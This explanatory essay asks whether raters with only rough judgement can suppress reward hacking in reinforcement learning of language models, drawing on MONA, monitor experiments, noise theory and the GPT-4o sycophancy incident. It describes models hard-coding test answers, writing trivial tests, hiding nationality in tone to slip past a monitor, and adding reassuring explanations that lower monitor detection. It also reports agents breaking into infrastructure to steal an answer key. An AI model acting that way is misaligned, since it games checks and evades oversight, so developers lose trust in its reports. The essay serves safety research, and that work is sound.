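# Can human raters with only rough judgement suppress reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

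## The claim that a rough sense of quality is enough

In reinforcement learning (RL), a trainer scores what a computer system does, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use RL in the later stages of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of the scores come directly or indirectly from people, who often cannot check the work in full. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including forms of cheating that the scorer misses. One argument holds that this problem is smaller than it seems, because it is enough for a rater to sense that something is odd and score it a little below honest work, without identifying the cheating.

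### From ratings to behaviour

A model's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing outputs or actions. For a language model, this rule assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises training as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the ones that scored well, and repeating the process with the same questions.

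The adjustment has a simple form. For an answer a to a request s, training moves the model's internal parameters θ according to

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that would make the answer more likely, and Ψ is a score for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

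In several common algorithms, Ψ is a relative score. The trainer samples a group of answers to one request and subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.775, so the first three get +0.025 each and the last gets −0.075. The model becomes less likely to produce the last answer, even though 0.7 looks like a decent score. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. After that division, the fourth answer gets the same negative value whether it scored 0.1 or 0.5 below the others. A slightly lower score can therefore be enough to discourage reward hacking, provided that the same group includes honest answers.

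People cannot score every answer in a process that may run to millions of batches. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide into three stages: collect human judgements on a sample of outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and optimise the policy against that second model's scores. The second model is the reward model. The human judgements are often comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to turn such choices into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

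P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer honest work to a cheat only 55 times in 100, the implied gap in r is about 0.2. If the reward model learns that gap correctly, it will apply it to every later output of the same kind, so even a weak human preference will consistently favor honest work during training.

A reward model in this sense learns from human ratings. Some experiments instead instruct a language model to score outputs. This model may or may not resemble a human rater, so results with one kind of rater are not direct evidence about the other.

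The other main source of scores is outcome reward, which a program computes from the result of the task. Lambert's example is a request for code that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A script runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read the code.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

A program that stores the three expected answers and returns them would earn full reward on that Fibonacci check without computing any Fibonacci numbers. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. The definition is close to the one in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes reward hacking as a persistent failure of language models that use tools, and cites reports from the evaluation group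 METR of hacking by OpenAI's o3 model.

The stored-answers program is a single-step hack because the whole trick is contained in one rated output. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) report a very similar case in *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, where a model they trained sometimes wrote a long if-else statement with one branch for each test.

A multi-step hack needs preparation. Suppose a model has to write both the code and the tests for a program that counts the items in a list. It first writes a single test, which correctly checks that an empty list gives zero. It then writes a program that always returns zero, and the program passes. Neither step is worth much alone, because a weak test doesn't help a sound program and the useless program would fail any serious test. Farquhar and colleagues' definition requires at least two such steps, which must be jointly necessary for the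 high return and individually insufficient.

What makes such preparation pay is the way that ordinary RL assigns credit. It trains each action on the sum of the rewards that follow it,

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The reward for the passing program flows back to the feeble test, and training makes feeble tests more common.

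Designers have some choice over how much counts as one step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a step could be a mouse click or a whole report. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume that raters judge single steps more easily than long sequences, since one action gives the model less opportunity to undermine the evaluation and cannot take the task as far into unfamiliar situations. They also assume that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. Both assumptions are plausible, but they weaken as the steps get longer.

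*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter, mathematical definition. It compares two reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in training, and calls the pair hackable if there are two policies that the true reward ranks one way and the proxy ranks the other. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so a proxy can be harmless even though it ignores the kitchen.

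However, Skalse and colleagues prove that when all possible policies are considered, including those that choose between actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A human rating that misses important aspects of quality will not realistically meet either condition, so some possible policies will be hacks that get higher ratings than honest work. Any defence of rough ratings must therefore rest on which policies training actually reaches.

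### Where the claim comes from

David Lindner of Google DeepMind is one of the researchers behind MONA, a training method in which each step earns only its own reward plus a rater's forecast of its usefulness. In a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, he argued that the early moves of a multi-step hack tend to look "very weird" for the task at hand. A rater who didn't know a hack was under way would still see no reason to favour such a move. If the rater scored it below some alternative, training would not push the model towards it.

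Filan was sceptical and questioned the test-writing example. The rater in that experiment was instructed to score the tests for correctness, and a trivial test is correct, so Filan asked why training would avoid trivial tests.

Lindner first answered that if the rater scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score alike and training would favour neither, so the outcome would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. Filan did not find this reassuring, since trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner also answered that the rater did not score only correctness, because it was a language model and probably had some preference for more comprehensive tests, whatever its instructions. This was "somewhat intentional", because the rater was meant to simulate people who cannot evaluate the task perfectly but have "a rough sense" that writing the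 same test case every time is odd.

Filan then said that ratings lie on a spectrum, and that if preparing a hack even slightly lowers the model's immediate reward, training will steer the model away from it, so "you don't even need a perfect human". Lindner agreed, and expected the good strategy to score somewhat higher even under a noisy or imperfect rating.

The exchange gives this attractive argument only thin support. The rater in the experiment was a language model, and it is an assumption that it behaves like a moderately attentive person. Lindner also said that the team had not run a version in which the rater scored correctness alone, so the idea that a slight preference for thorough tests explains the result is an informed guess. Finally, the conversation was about MONA, where later rewards do not flow back to earlier steps. Whether a slightly lower score is enough under ordinary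 RL, which is common in practice, is a separate question.

### Four premises

Behind the claim stand four premises, each of which could fail while the others held.

1. Raters see the relevant part of the strategy.
2. The hack looks worse to them, on average, than honest work.
3. That difference in rating outweighs whatever else the hack earns.
4. Training does not turn up versions of the hack that look as good as honest work.

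The premise about seeing comes first because raters cannot respond to what they cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people's judgements of flat images. The people wanted it to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between them and the object, where they could not tell that it wasn't grasping it. Their sense of what looked odd may have been excellent, but the images did not show the problem. The same can happen in a coding task if the rater sees a program and a list of passed tests but not the tests themselves. Casper and colleagues distinguish this from cases where people have all the information and still judge badly. They note that a shortage of time or attention can blur the distinction, since a rater who skims a long output has in effect not seen most of it.

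Premise 2 is about averages, so it can hold even if a particular rater prefers a particular hack to a particular piece of honest work. It requires only rough judgement, meaning ratings that track quality better than chance but miss important aspects of it, provided that raters also tend to rate the hack in question below honest work. A rater may be good at telling strong answers from weak ones in general and still favour one specific kind of bad answer, such as flattery, which rarely looks weird to the person receiving it. Lambert recalls an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet, and remarks that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive.

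Let d be the average rating of honest work minus the average rating of the hack, and let b be the extra reward that the hack collects from every other source. Premise 2 amounts to d > 0, but premise 3 requires d > b. In an invented example of the test-writing task, the rater gives thorough tests 0.8 and feeble ones 0.7, so d is 0.1. The model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.6, and all of the feeble ones, for a reward of 1.0, so b is 0.4. Under ordinary RL without discounting, the honest route totals 1.4 and the hack 1.7, so the hack earns more even though the rater scored it lower. If training judged the first step on its own rating alone, b would be zero and the same 0.1 difference would be enough. Filan's restatement leaves out this condition because the setting under discussion had already removed b.

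The last premise concerns search. Raters learn what looks odd from the outputs they have seen, but training then reinforces whatever scores well under their judgement. A clumsy hack may score lower than honest work while a tidier variant scores the same, and once the model happens to produce the tidier variant, training will strengthen it. So d has to stay larger than b for every variant that training reaches, including those nobody had in mind when the ratings began. Lindner conceded in the interview that very capable systems might find ways to make a bad strategy look good, but thought that the strategies they would find by default would look bad to people. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah are more cautious in writing. They offer no guarantees, and allow that the path to a serious multi-step hack might also be the one that seems best to humans at every step. In that case, raters would notice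 nothing odd, and premises 2 and 4 would both fail.

### What reliable suppression would require

"Suppress" could mean that low ratings reduce a hack the model has already begun to produce, or merely that they fail to reward it, so that it stays as rare as it was at the start. The second sense is weaker because the outcome depends on the model's initial habits, which was Filan's worry about the trivial tests. In either case, success has to be measured outside the training signal, because a hack that fools the raters will raise their scores and make the run look healthy to anyone who sees only those scores. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their coding task by checking the finished programs against high-quality tests that were not used in training.

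Suppressing reward hacking reliably means doing so across repeated training runs. One run without hacking is weak evidence because RL depends heavily on chance, including the order of the data and the outputs the model happens to sample early on. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten random seeds for each training method. Success should also carry over to other tasks, but raters who can spot a weak test may not have a similar instinct for a legal brief or a piece of biology. Researchers also tend to study hacking in environments they built to make one known hack easy to observe.

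The hardest requirement is for suppression to last as training continues and models become more capable. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from two earlier studies in which the true reward and the proxy rise together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. An evaluation just before the collapse would have shown no problem. RLHF has a milder version of this problem. Lambert cites a 2022 experiment that trained separate reward models on two halves of a preference dataset. The policy was trained against one model, and its gains at first carried over to the other, but this stopped after about 150,000 training samples. Farquhar and colleagues expect such gaps between what designers want and what they reward to matter more as RL gets better at exploring and optimising. A rater's sense of what looks odd may not improve as quickly.

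## Random and systematic rating errors

Two equally accurate raters can have opposite effects on training. Suppose each misses one reward hack in ten. The first is occasionally distracted and misses hacks at random. The second misses only hacks that come with a confident explanation, which make up a tenth of all hacks at the start of training. A model trained by the first rater can't make its hacks more likely to be missed, but one trained by the second can learn to add confident explanations.

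*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in raters that mark outputs as right or wrong. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is actually right. The rater then accepts a constant share of wrong outputs (the wrongful approval rate) and rejects a constant share of right ones throughout training. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the task and on other features of the output, such as whether the answer contains a certain word. The error rates can then change during training as the model produces more or fewer outputs with that feature.

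Rating errors are systematic if the model can influence them and random if it can't, whatever their cause. For example, a rater who is careless on Friday afternoons makes random errors, because the model can't control when the rater reads its work. Skimming anything over two pages is also a lapse of attention, but it causes systematic errors because the model can control how much it writes.

### Why training averages out one and exploits the other

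Write each rating as the true quality q of an answer plus an error e. The average update then has two parts:

average Δθ ∝ E[q · ∇ log π(a | s)] + E[e · ∇ log π(a | s)]

If e is unrelated to the answer, the second part is zero. Mistakes in an answer's favour push the model towards it as often as mistakes against it push the model away. What remains is scatter, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. For example, if honest work deserves 0.1 more than a hack and individual ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single comparison reveals very little. With 200 ratings of each kind, the difference is twice its standard error. (For yes-or-no ratings, random errors also shrink the average gap between right and wrong answers, since a mistake about a right answer can only lower its score.)

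If e is instead +0.3 whenever an answer includes a confident explanation, the second part is no longer zero, and more ratings only make the push towards explanations steadier. As the error makes these explanations more common, the rater is wrong more often.

Random rating errors can become systematic when a reward model is trained on them. If a few careless ratings happened to favour answers with bullet points, the reward model may learn to favour bullet points, and the policy can exploit that consistent bias. This is one plausible explanation for the experiment Lambert cites, in which gains against one reward model stopped carrying over to another trained on different ratings.

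Egashira and colleagues tested both random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models using a checking program that had the right answers, then made the program err in chosen ways. With no errors, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The results were much worse when the program accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still showed mostly sound working, and levelled off below its normal accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checking, gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against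 85.6% without errors.

The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth on either side, and then only those on one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results. For errors triggered by particular phrases, the most important factors were how often the model already used the phrase and whether its answers containing the phrase were truly better or worse than its average. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

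Wrongful rejections did less damage than wrongful approvals. When the program rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. A rater who wrongly rejects some honest work may therefore waste a lot of training without encouraging hacks, as long as the rater still approves other honest work.

Some systematic errors also go unexploited. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in model raters. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Planted errors may also be unusually easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead examines the persistent, task-specific errors in an existing set of coding tests. According to the survey, such leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and the wrongful approvals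 did not grow over 800 steps. All of this evidence comes from programs and model raters, so it shows how training responds to a given kind of error but not which errors people make.

### The condition for suppression

How good does a rater have to be? Let G be the extra reward that a hack earns over honest work before any penalty. The rater flags a share D of hacks (the detection rate) and a share F of honest outputs (the false alarm rate), and each flagged output loses P. On average a hack then loses P × D and honest work loses P × F, so honest work comes out ahead when

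P × (D − F) > G

This is the earlier requirement that d exceed b, where the rating difference d is now P × (D − F) and the hack's other gains b are G. Only the difference between D and F matters, so a rater who flags 40% of hacks and 10% of honest outputs gives the same average advantage as one who flags 90% and 60%. A bigger penalty can make up for a weaker rater as long as D is larger than F.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide realistic values in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model redefine the function meant to test its code. A program earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3.0 if the rater flagged it. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 before penalties. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the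 time at the point where hacking usually broke out, so they earned 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 = 1.55 on average, assuming they all compiled. G is therefore 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95.

The authors simulated a 90% accurate rater by taking the true labels and flipping one in ten at random. With that rater:

- Hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.
- Honest work earns 1.55 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Both match the values in the paper. (The paper describes the false alarms as hitting 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires them to hit 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones.)

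The same values also give results that Wong and colleagues don't report. If a rater has accuracy A on both hacks and honest work, D − F is 2A − 1. With a penalty of 3.0, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. A 70% accurate rater has a D − F of only 0.4, so the penalty must be above about 4.9. A 50% accurate rater flags hacks and honest work equally often, so no penalty is large enough.

That is a much stiffer requirement than "slightly better than chance". The reason is that the loophole pays so well compared with honest work, which fails about two times in three. If the model solves a share s of problems honestly, G is 3.0 × (1 − s), and the requirement relaxes as s rises:

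| Honest solve rate | G | Break-even accuracy with a penalty of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.40 | 90% |
| 35% | 1.95 | 82.5% |
| 49% | 1.53 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 60% |

The 20% and 49% rows use the model's solve rates at the start of training on the hardest and easiest of Wong and colleagues' three problem sets. They did find less hacking on easier problems. On the hardest set, a 90% accurate rater starts exactly at break-even and rises above it only as the model gets better at solving problems without hacking.

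Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) compares answers to the same problem, so the solve rate on each problem matters more than the average across problems. On a problem that the model never solves (the 0% row), honest attempts earn 0.2 after false alarms and hacks still earn 0.8. Training would therefore reinforce hacking on the hardest problems even while it discouraged hacking on the rest, and the hacking learned on the hardest problems could spread to others.

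Overall accuracy can also mislead. Qwen3 235B, one of the model raters that Wong and colleagues measured before training, was 85.7% accurate on coding outputs but detected only 67.3% of hacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. Multiplying the difference between these two rates by 3.0 gives 1.91, just short of the required 1.95. Its overall accuracy was high partly because the test set had more honest outputs than hacks. Another model rater, Kimi K2.5, detected 87.1% of hacks with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, which gives 2.47, well above the requirement.

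Making a rater more suspicious can help even if its accuracy falls. The experiments also used a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. At one setting, it detected 51% of hacks and raised false alarms on 9.6% of honest outputs. At a stricter setting, it detected 88% of hacks and raised false alarms on 39.7% of honest outputs. Accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, but the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (D − F) rose from 0.41 to 0.48. By this measure, human raters who want to discourage hacking should probably mark down work that merely looks suspicious, even though this will often penalize honest work.

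This has a limit, because the model has more than two options. With a 70% accurate rater and a penalty of 4.9, honest work and hacking both earn a little under 0.1. A trivial program that compiles but doesn't attempt the problem earns 0.5 if the rater never flags it. Random errors would penalise that program as often as any other non-hack, so it earns more than honest work or hacking only if the rater systematically misses it. A few of the runs in the study ended roughly this way.

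### The noise threshold in *Rate or Fate?*

The suppression condition compares two averages at one moment. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) follow training from start to finish in a simpler case, where the rater's yes-or-no verdict is the only reward. Their central quantity is J, the share of right answers the rater accepts minus the share of wrong answers the rater accepts. If the wrong answers are hacks and the right ones are honest, J equals D − F. A hack earns no other reward here, so G is zero and the condition reduces to J > 0.

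The derivation starts from p, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to some question. Once GRPO has rescaled the ratings by their standard deviation σ, right answers score J/σ more than wrong ones on average. Feeding this difference into the update rule gives

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and if it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero the model merely drifts. A poor rater with a positive J slows training down (a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps) but the destination is the same, hence the title's contrast between rate and fate.

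Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
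| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction near zero is striking, and a rater that wrongly accepted 70% of bad answers still produced a small improvement. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with clear differences remaining, so the experiment doesn't establish that all the positive settings would eventually reach the same performance. The researchers say they are agnostic about this.

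The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that wrongful approvals are worse than wrongful rejections. One reason, according to the equation, is that σ at the model's starting accuracy is more than twice as large for the rater that over-approves, because it approves many wrong answers. The same J therefore moves the model less than half as fast. Near the end of training, the over-approving rater has the smaller σ, because few wrong answers remain for it to approve.

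The result rests on several assumptions. Ratings are yes or no, and errors occur independently, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. Updates are small and use fresh samples from the current model, and the equation describes average behaviour, ignoring random variation between samples. The model must also produce a right answer at least occasionally, since training cannot strengthen something that never occurs. The basic version of the result has no KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the model from moving far from where it started. With that penalty, training stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a worse rater leaves more wrong answers at that point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also derives a worse end point under random noise. In practice, noise can therefore affect where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

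The harm from random errors varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a set of competition mathematics problems after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. In another study, with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and setting.

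This is the most favourable theory available for the claim that rough judgement is enough. It shows that a rater can be wrong very often and still steer training correctly, if the errors are random and nothing else rewards the hack. However, it assumes that errors are independent coin flips, which excludes errors that a policy could learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a comparable theory for those errors the largest gap in the field.

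### The argument from regular human errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that human rating errors are mostly systematic and therefore dangerous. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a system that learns to predict their ratings as well as possible will therefore learn the errors too, and more data from the same raters would only make it better at predicting their mistakes. A system that maximises those ratings will produce outputs that people mistakenly rate highly. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

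In the published dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that small, predictable errors in a reward model are fine only if the human ratings are roughly right everywhere. The other had asked why a model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" should be a catastrophe, since it seems we would lose only some value in the places where it is wrong. The first participant considers the word "bias" misleading because human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of situation, and a strong optimiser ends up in those situations.

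The suppression condition can use a single detection rate D only when errors are random. When errors are systematic, each variant of a hack has its own detection rate, and P × (D − F) has to exceed G for every variant that training reaches. Suppose the two raters who each miss one hack in ten also have a 10% false alarm rate. Under the coding rewards, the rater who misses at random leaves every hack worth 0.8 on average, against 1.25 for honest work. The rater with systematic errors reduces most hacks to 0.5, but a hack with a confident explanation keeps the full 3.5. Raising the penalty makes this worse, because it sometimes falls on honest work but never on that hack. Yudkowsky's core argument is therefore right that one reliable blind spot can defeat a rater whose average performance is more than good enough.

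The reply about small errors is also partly right under this condition. In this example, honest work wins as long as the detection rate for each variant stays above 75%. A confident explanation that lowered detection from 90% to 80% would cause a systematic error, but training would still favour honest work. Many systematic errors also have nothing to do with hacking, such as when a rater who dislikes semicolons causes the model to use fewer of them.

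A blind spot in the raters' judgement also doesn't matter if the policy never produces outputs that exploit it during training. The policy can produce such outputs without understanding its raters, but the rare phrases that died out in Egashira and colleagues' experiment suggest that it can fail to do so, at least with small models and short runs. The sceptical participant in the dialogue argues that a system has no detailed picture of how people rate early in training, so it might learn simpler lessons such as "don't hurt people" first. The other participant worries that whenever following the ratings differs from doing what people want during training, following the ratings earns more reward.

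Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns perfect learning and perfect maximisation, and current training is far from both. Whether his argument gets stronger as models improve depends on two opposing effects. A more capable model solves more problems honestly, which shrinks G and lets weaker raters succeed. It also tries more variants of each hack, which can only lower the worst detection rate or leave it unchanged. If raters flag some variant less often than honest work, D − F is negative and even a G of zero does not help. The second effect therefore looks more important in the long run, particularly as developers tend to give better models harder problems, which raises G again.

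Even if human errors are regular, developers may not be able to learn them from ratings alone and subtract them. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing people's behaviour is not enough to work out what they want when they systematically fall short of rationality in unknown ways. The same difficulty applies to ratings. A rater who consistently prefers short test suites may value brevity or may fail to notice what the short ones leave out, and the ratings look the same in either case. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether programs that passed the short suites later fail in use.

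## Whether reward hacks look weird to raters

Lindner's argument holds only if hacks look strange even to raters who have never heard of them. That depends on what people find strange, and on whether they still find it strange when they see one output at a time.

### What "weird" means here

An action looks weird to a rater if it is unexpected for the task and the rater can see no reason for it. Deleting half a file is an unexpected way to fix one bug, but many raters will accept it if a note says the deleted half was a duplicate, whether or not that is true.

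Raters who penalize weird outputs can miss harmful flattery because it seems normal, and can mark down a brilliant board game move because it looks like a mistake. Their sense of weirdness helps only if the model's weird outputs are worse on average than its normal ones. Training can shrink this difference, because low ratings remove the weird-looking hacks first and leave the others.

A rater puzzled by a step can mark it down or give it no credit. In the interview with Filan, Lindner imagined a rater thinking "I don't know why I should specifically up-weight this", which sounds like withholding credit. If training uses scores relative to the group average, withholding credit discourages the step only when some of the alternatives score higher. For example, a rater might give 1 to any step with a clear purpose and 0 to everything else. If three of four sampled steps get 1, the average is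 0.75 and the odd step's relative score is −0.75, which penalizes it. If all four get the same score, the odd step stays about as common as it was.

### The first steps of a hack

Lindner expects set-up steps to look odd because they help only later, and a rater who doesn't foresee the benefit sees only wasted effort. His best example is probably Camera Dropbox, a small grid world that Farquhar and colleagues used to study multi-step hacks. The program is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The hack is to park one block where it obstructs the camera's view, then push both blocks into the hole for double the reward. Anyone watching would see a block moved to a spot that looks useless, and could prefer a direct push without thinking about the camera.

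Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which the step that sets up the hack doesn't need to look weird. They imagine a system trained to make money through a computer, which discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A basic scanner on outgoing code would catch this, but under ordinary RL the system might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing a file isn't weird, but it has no obvious benefit for the business either, so a rater who has never thought about scanners would not rate it above leaving the file alone. This argument only needs the set-up step to have no visible merit, which is an easier condition to meet than looking strange. Its conclusion is also weaker, because training would not remove the step if raters scored both options equally.

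Set-up steps can also look sensible. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up that reproduces the grid-world experiment, describes multi-step strategies as "individually innocuous", nearly the opposite of Lindner's description. This is a remark in the introduction, not a finding, but another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments supports it.

In that experiment, a language model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matches that decision only 70% of the time. A second language model penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Under ordinary RL, the first model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the rewrite. One applicant was a teacher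 with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that she had very little disposable income.

The warning is the more sensible of the two summaries. A rater who read it alone would have no reason to suspect it and might give it a good score. The hack is visible only when someone compares the two versions. The monitoring model's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

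MONA prevented this hack too, so its success there can't have come from a rater who found the summaries weird. The ratings may hardly have mattered. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model still left out explicit mentions and hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL began.

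A hack can also include text that makes it look less weird. Wong and colleagues looked for features of coding hacks that were associated with mistakes by their main model rater, and found explanations and reassuring printouts among them. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks in runs without a rater and 29% in runs where the rater could impose a penalty. Labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features became more common even though neither reliably fooled the rater on any single output, as each had a correlation of only about −0.03 with the rater's mistakes. These results don't show whether people would fall for the same explanations.

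### Intricate hacks and simple ones

Some kinds of hack should look stranger than others. In *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), Beren Millidge sorts hacks by how complicated they are to describe, compared with the behaviour the designers wanted. At the complicated end is a program that learns a sequence of twitches in an Atari game, which triggers a memory error in the emulator and produces an enormous score. The sequence looks random and is useless in any other game. At the simple end is a coding model that finds the file containing the tests and edits them so that they always pass, a strategy that works in almost any coding task.

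Millidge expects intricate hacks to become less of a problem as developers train larger models on more varied tasks, because a trick that works in only one place resembles overfitting, which has standard remedies. Simple hacks are a harder problem, because neural networks seem to favour simple solutions, and these hacks are simpler than honest work and earn more reward. Honest behaviour is then "metastable", meaning that it lasts only until training explores far enough to find something that scores higher. Millidge acknowledges that these are early thoughts, not yet tested by experiments.

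Millidge puts the coding hacks of OpenAI's o3 in the simple class, and admits to worrying too little about reward hacking at first because the Atari cases were misleading. Wong and colleagues mention a more recent incident that fits the same class, in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in may have been intricate, but the strategy of finding the answers and copying them is very simple and general.

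A rough sense of oddness would easily catch the Atari twitching. Unfortunately, that is the class of hack that Millidge expects to fade anyway.

Some simple hacks, such as editing the tests or stealing an answer key, look extremely weird to anyone who sees them happen. They are still hard to suppress because they increase reward on nearly every task. The rater's disapproval has to outweigh the gain on all of those tasks, and a disguise that works on one will also work on many others. Other simple hacks, such as flattery, never look weird. Millidge suspects that pleasing users this way will always be easier than solving their problems, and flattery fits into almost any conversation.

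Some simple hacks also look weird only in bulk, such as the trivial tests in the test-writing experiment. A single test on an empty list is unremarkable and seems strange only when the same test appears on problem after problem. A rater who scores outputs one at a time may never notice the repetition. Two incidents at OpenAI suggest that this matters in practice.

### The GPT-4o update

Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, some testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes their work as "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend a lot of time with each new model to get a feel for it.

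Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts agree that there were concerns before launch but differ on how specific they were.

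The testers' impression never entered the reward, however, because they were advising on whether to release a model that had already been trained. In deciding on the release, OpenAI gave more weight to its automated evaluations, which looked good, and to trials with a small share of users, who preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28, after users complained.

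The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, the update is a real example of the third premise failing, because reward from other sources outweighed the part that favoured less sycophantic answers.

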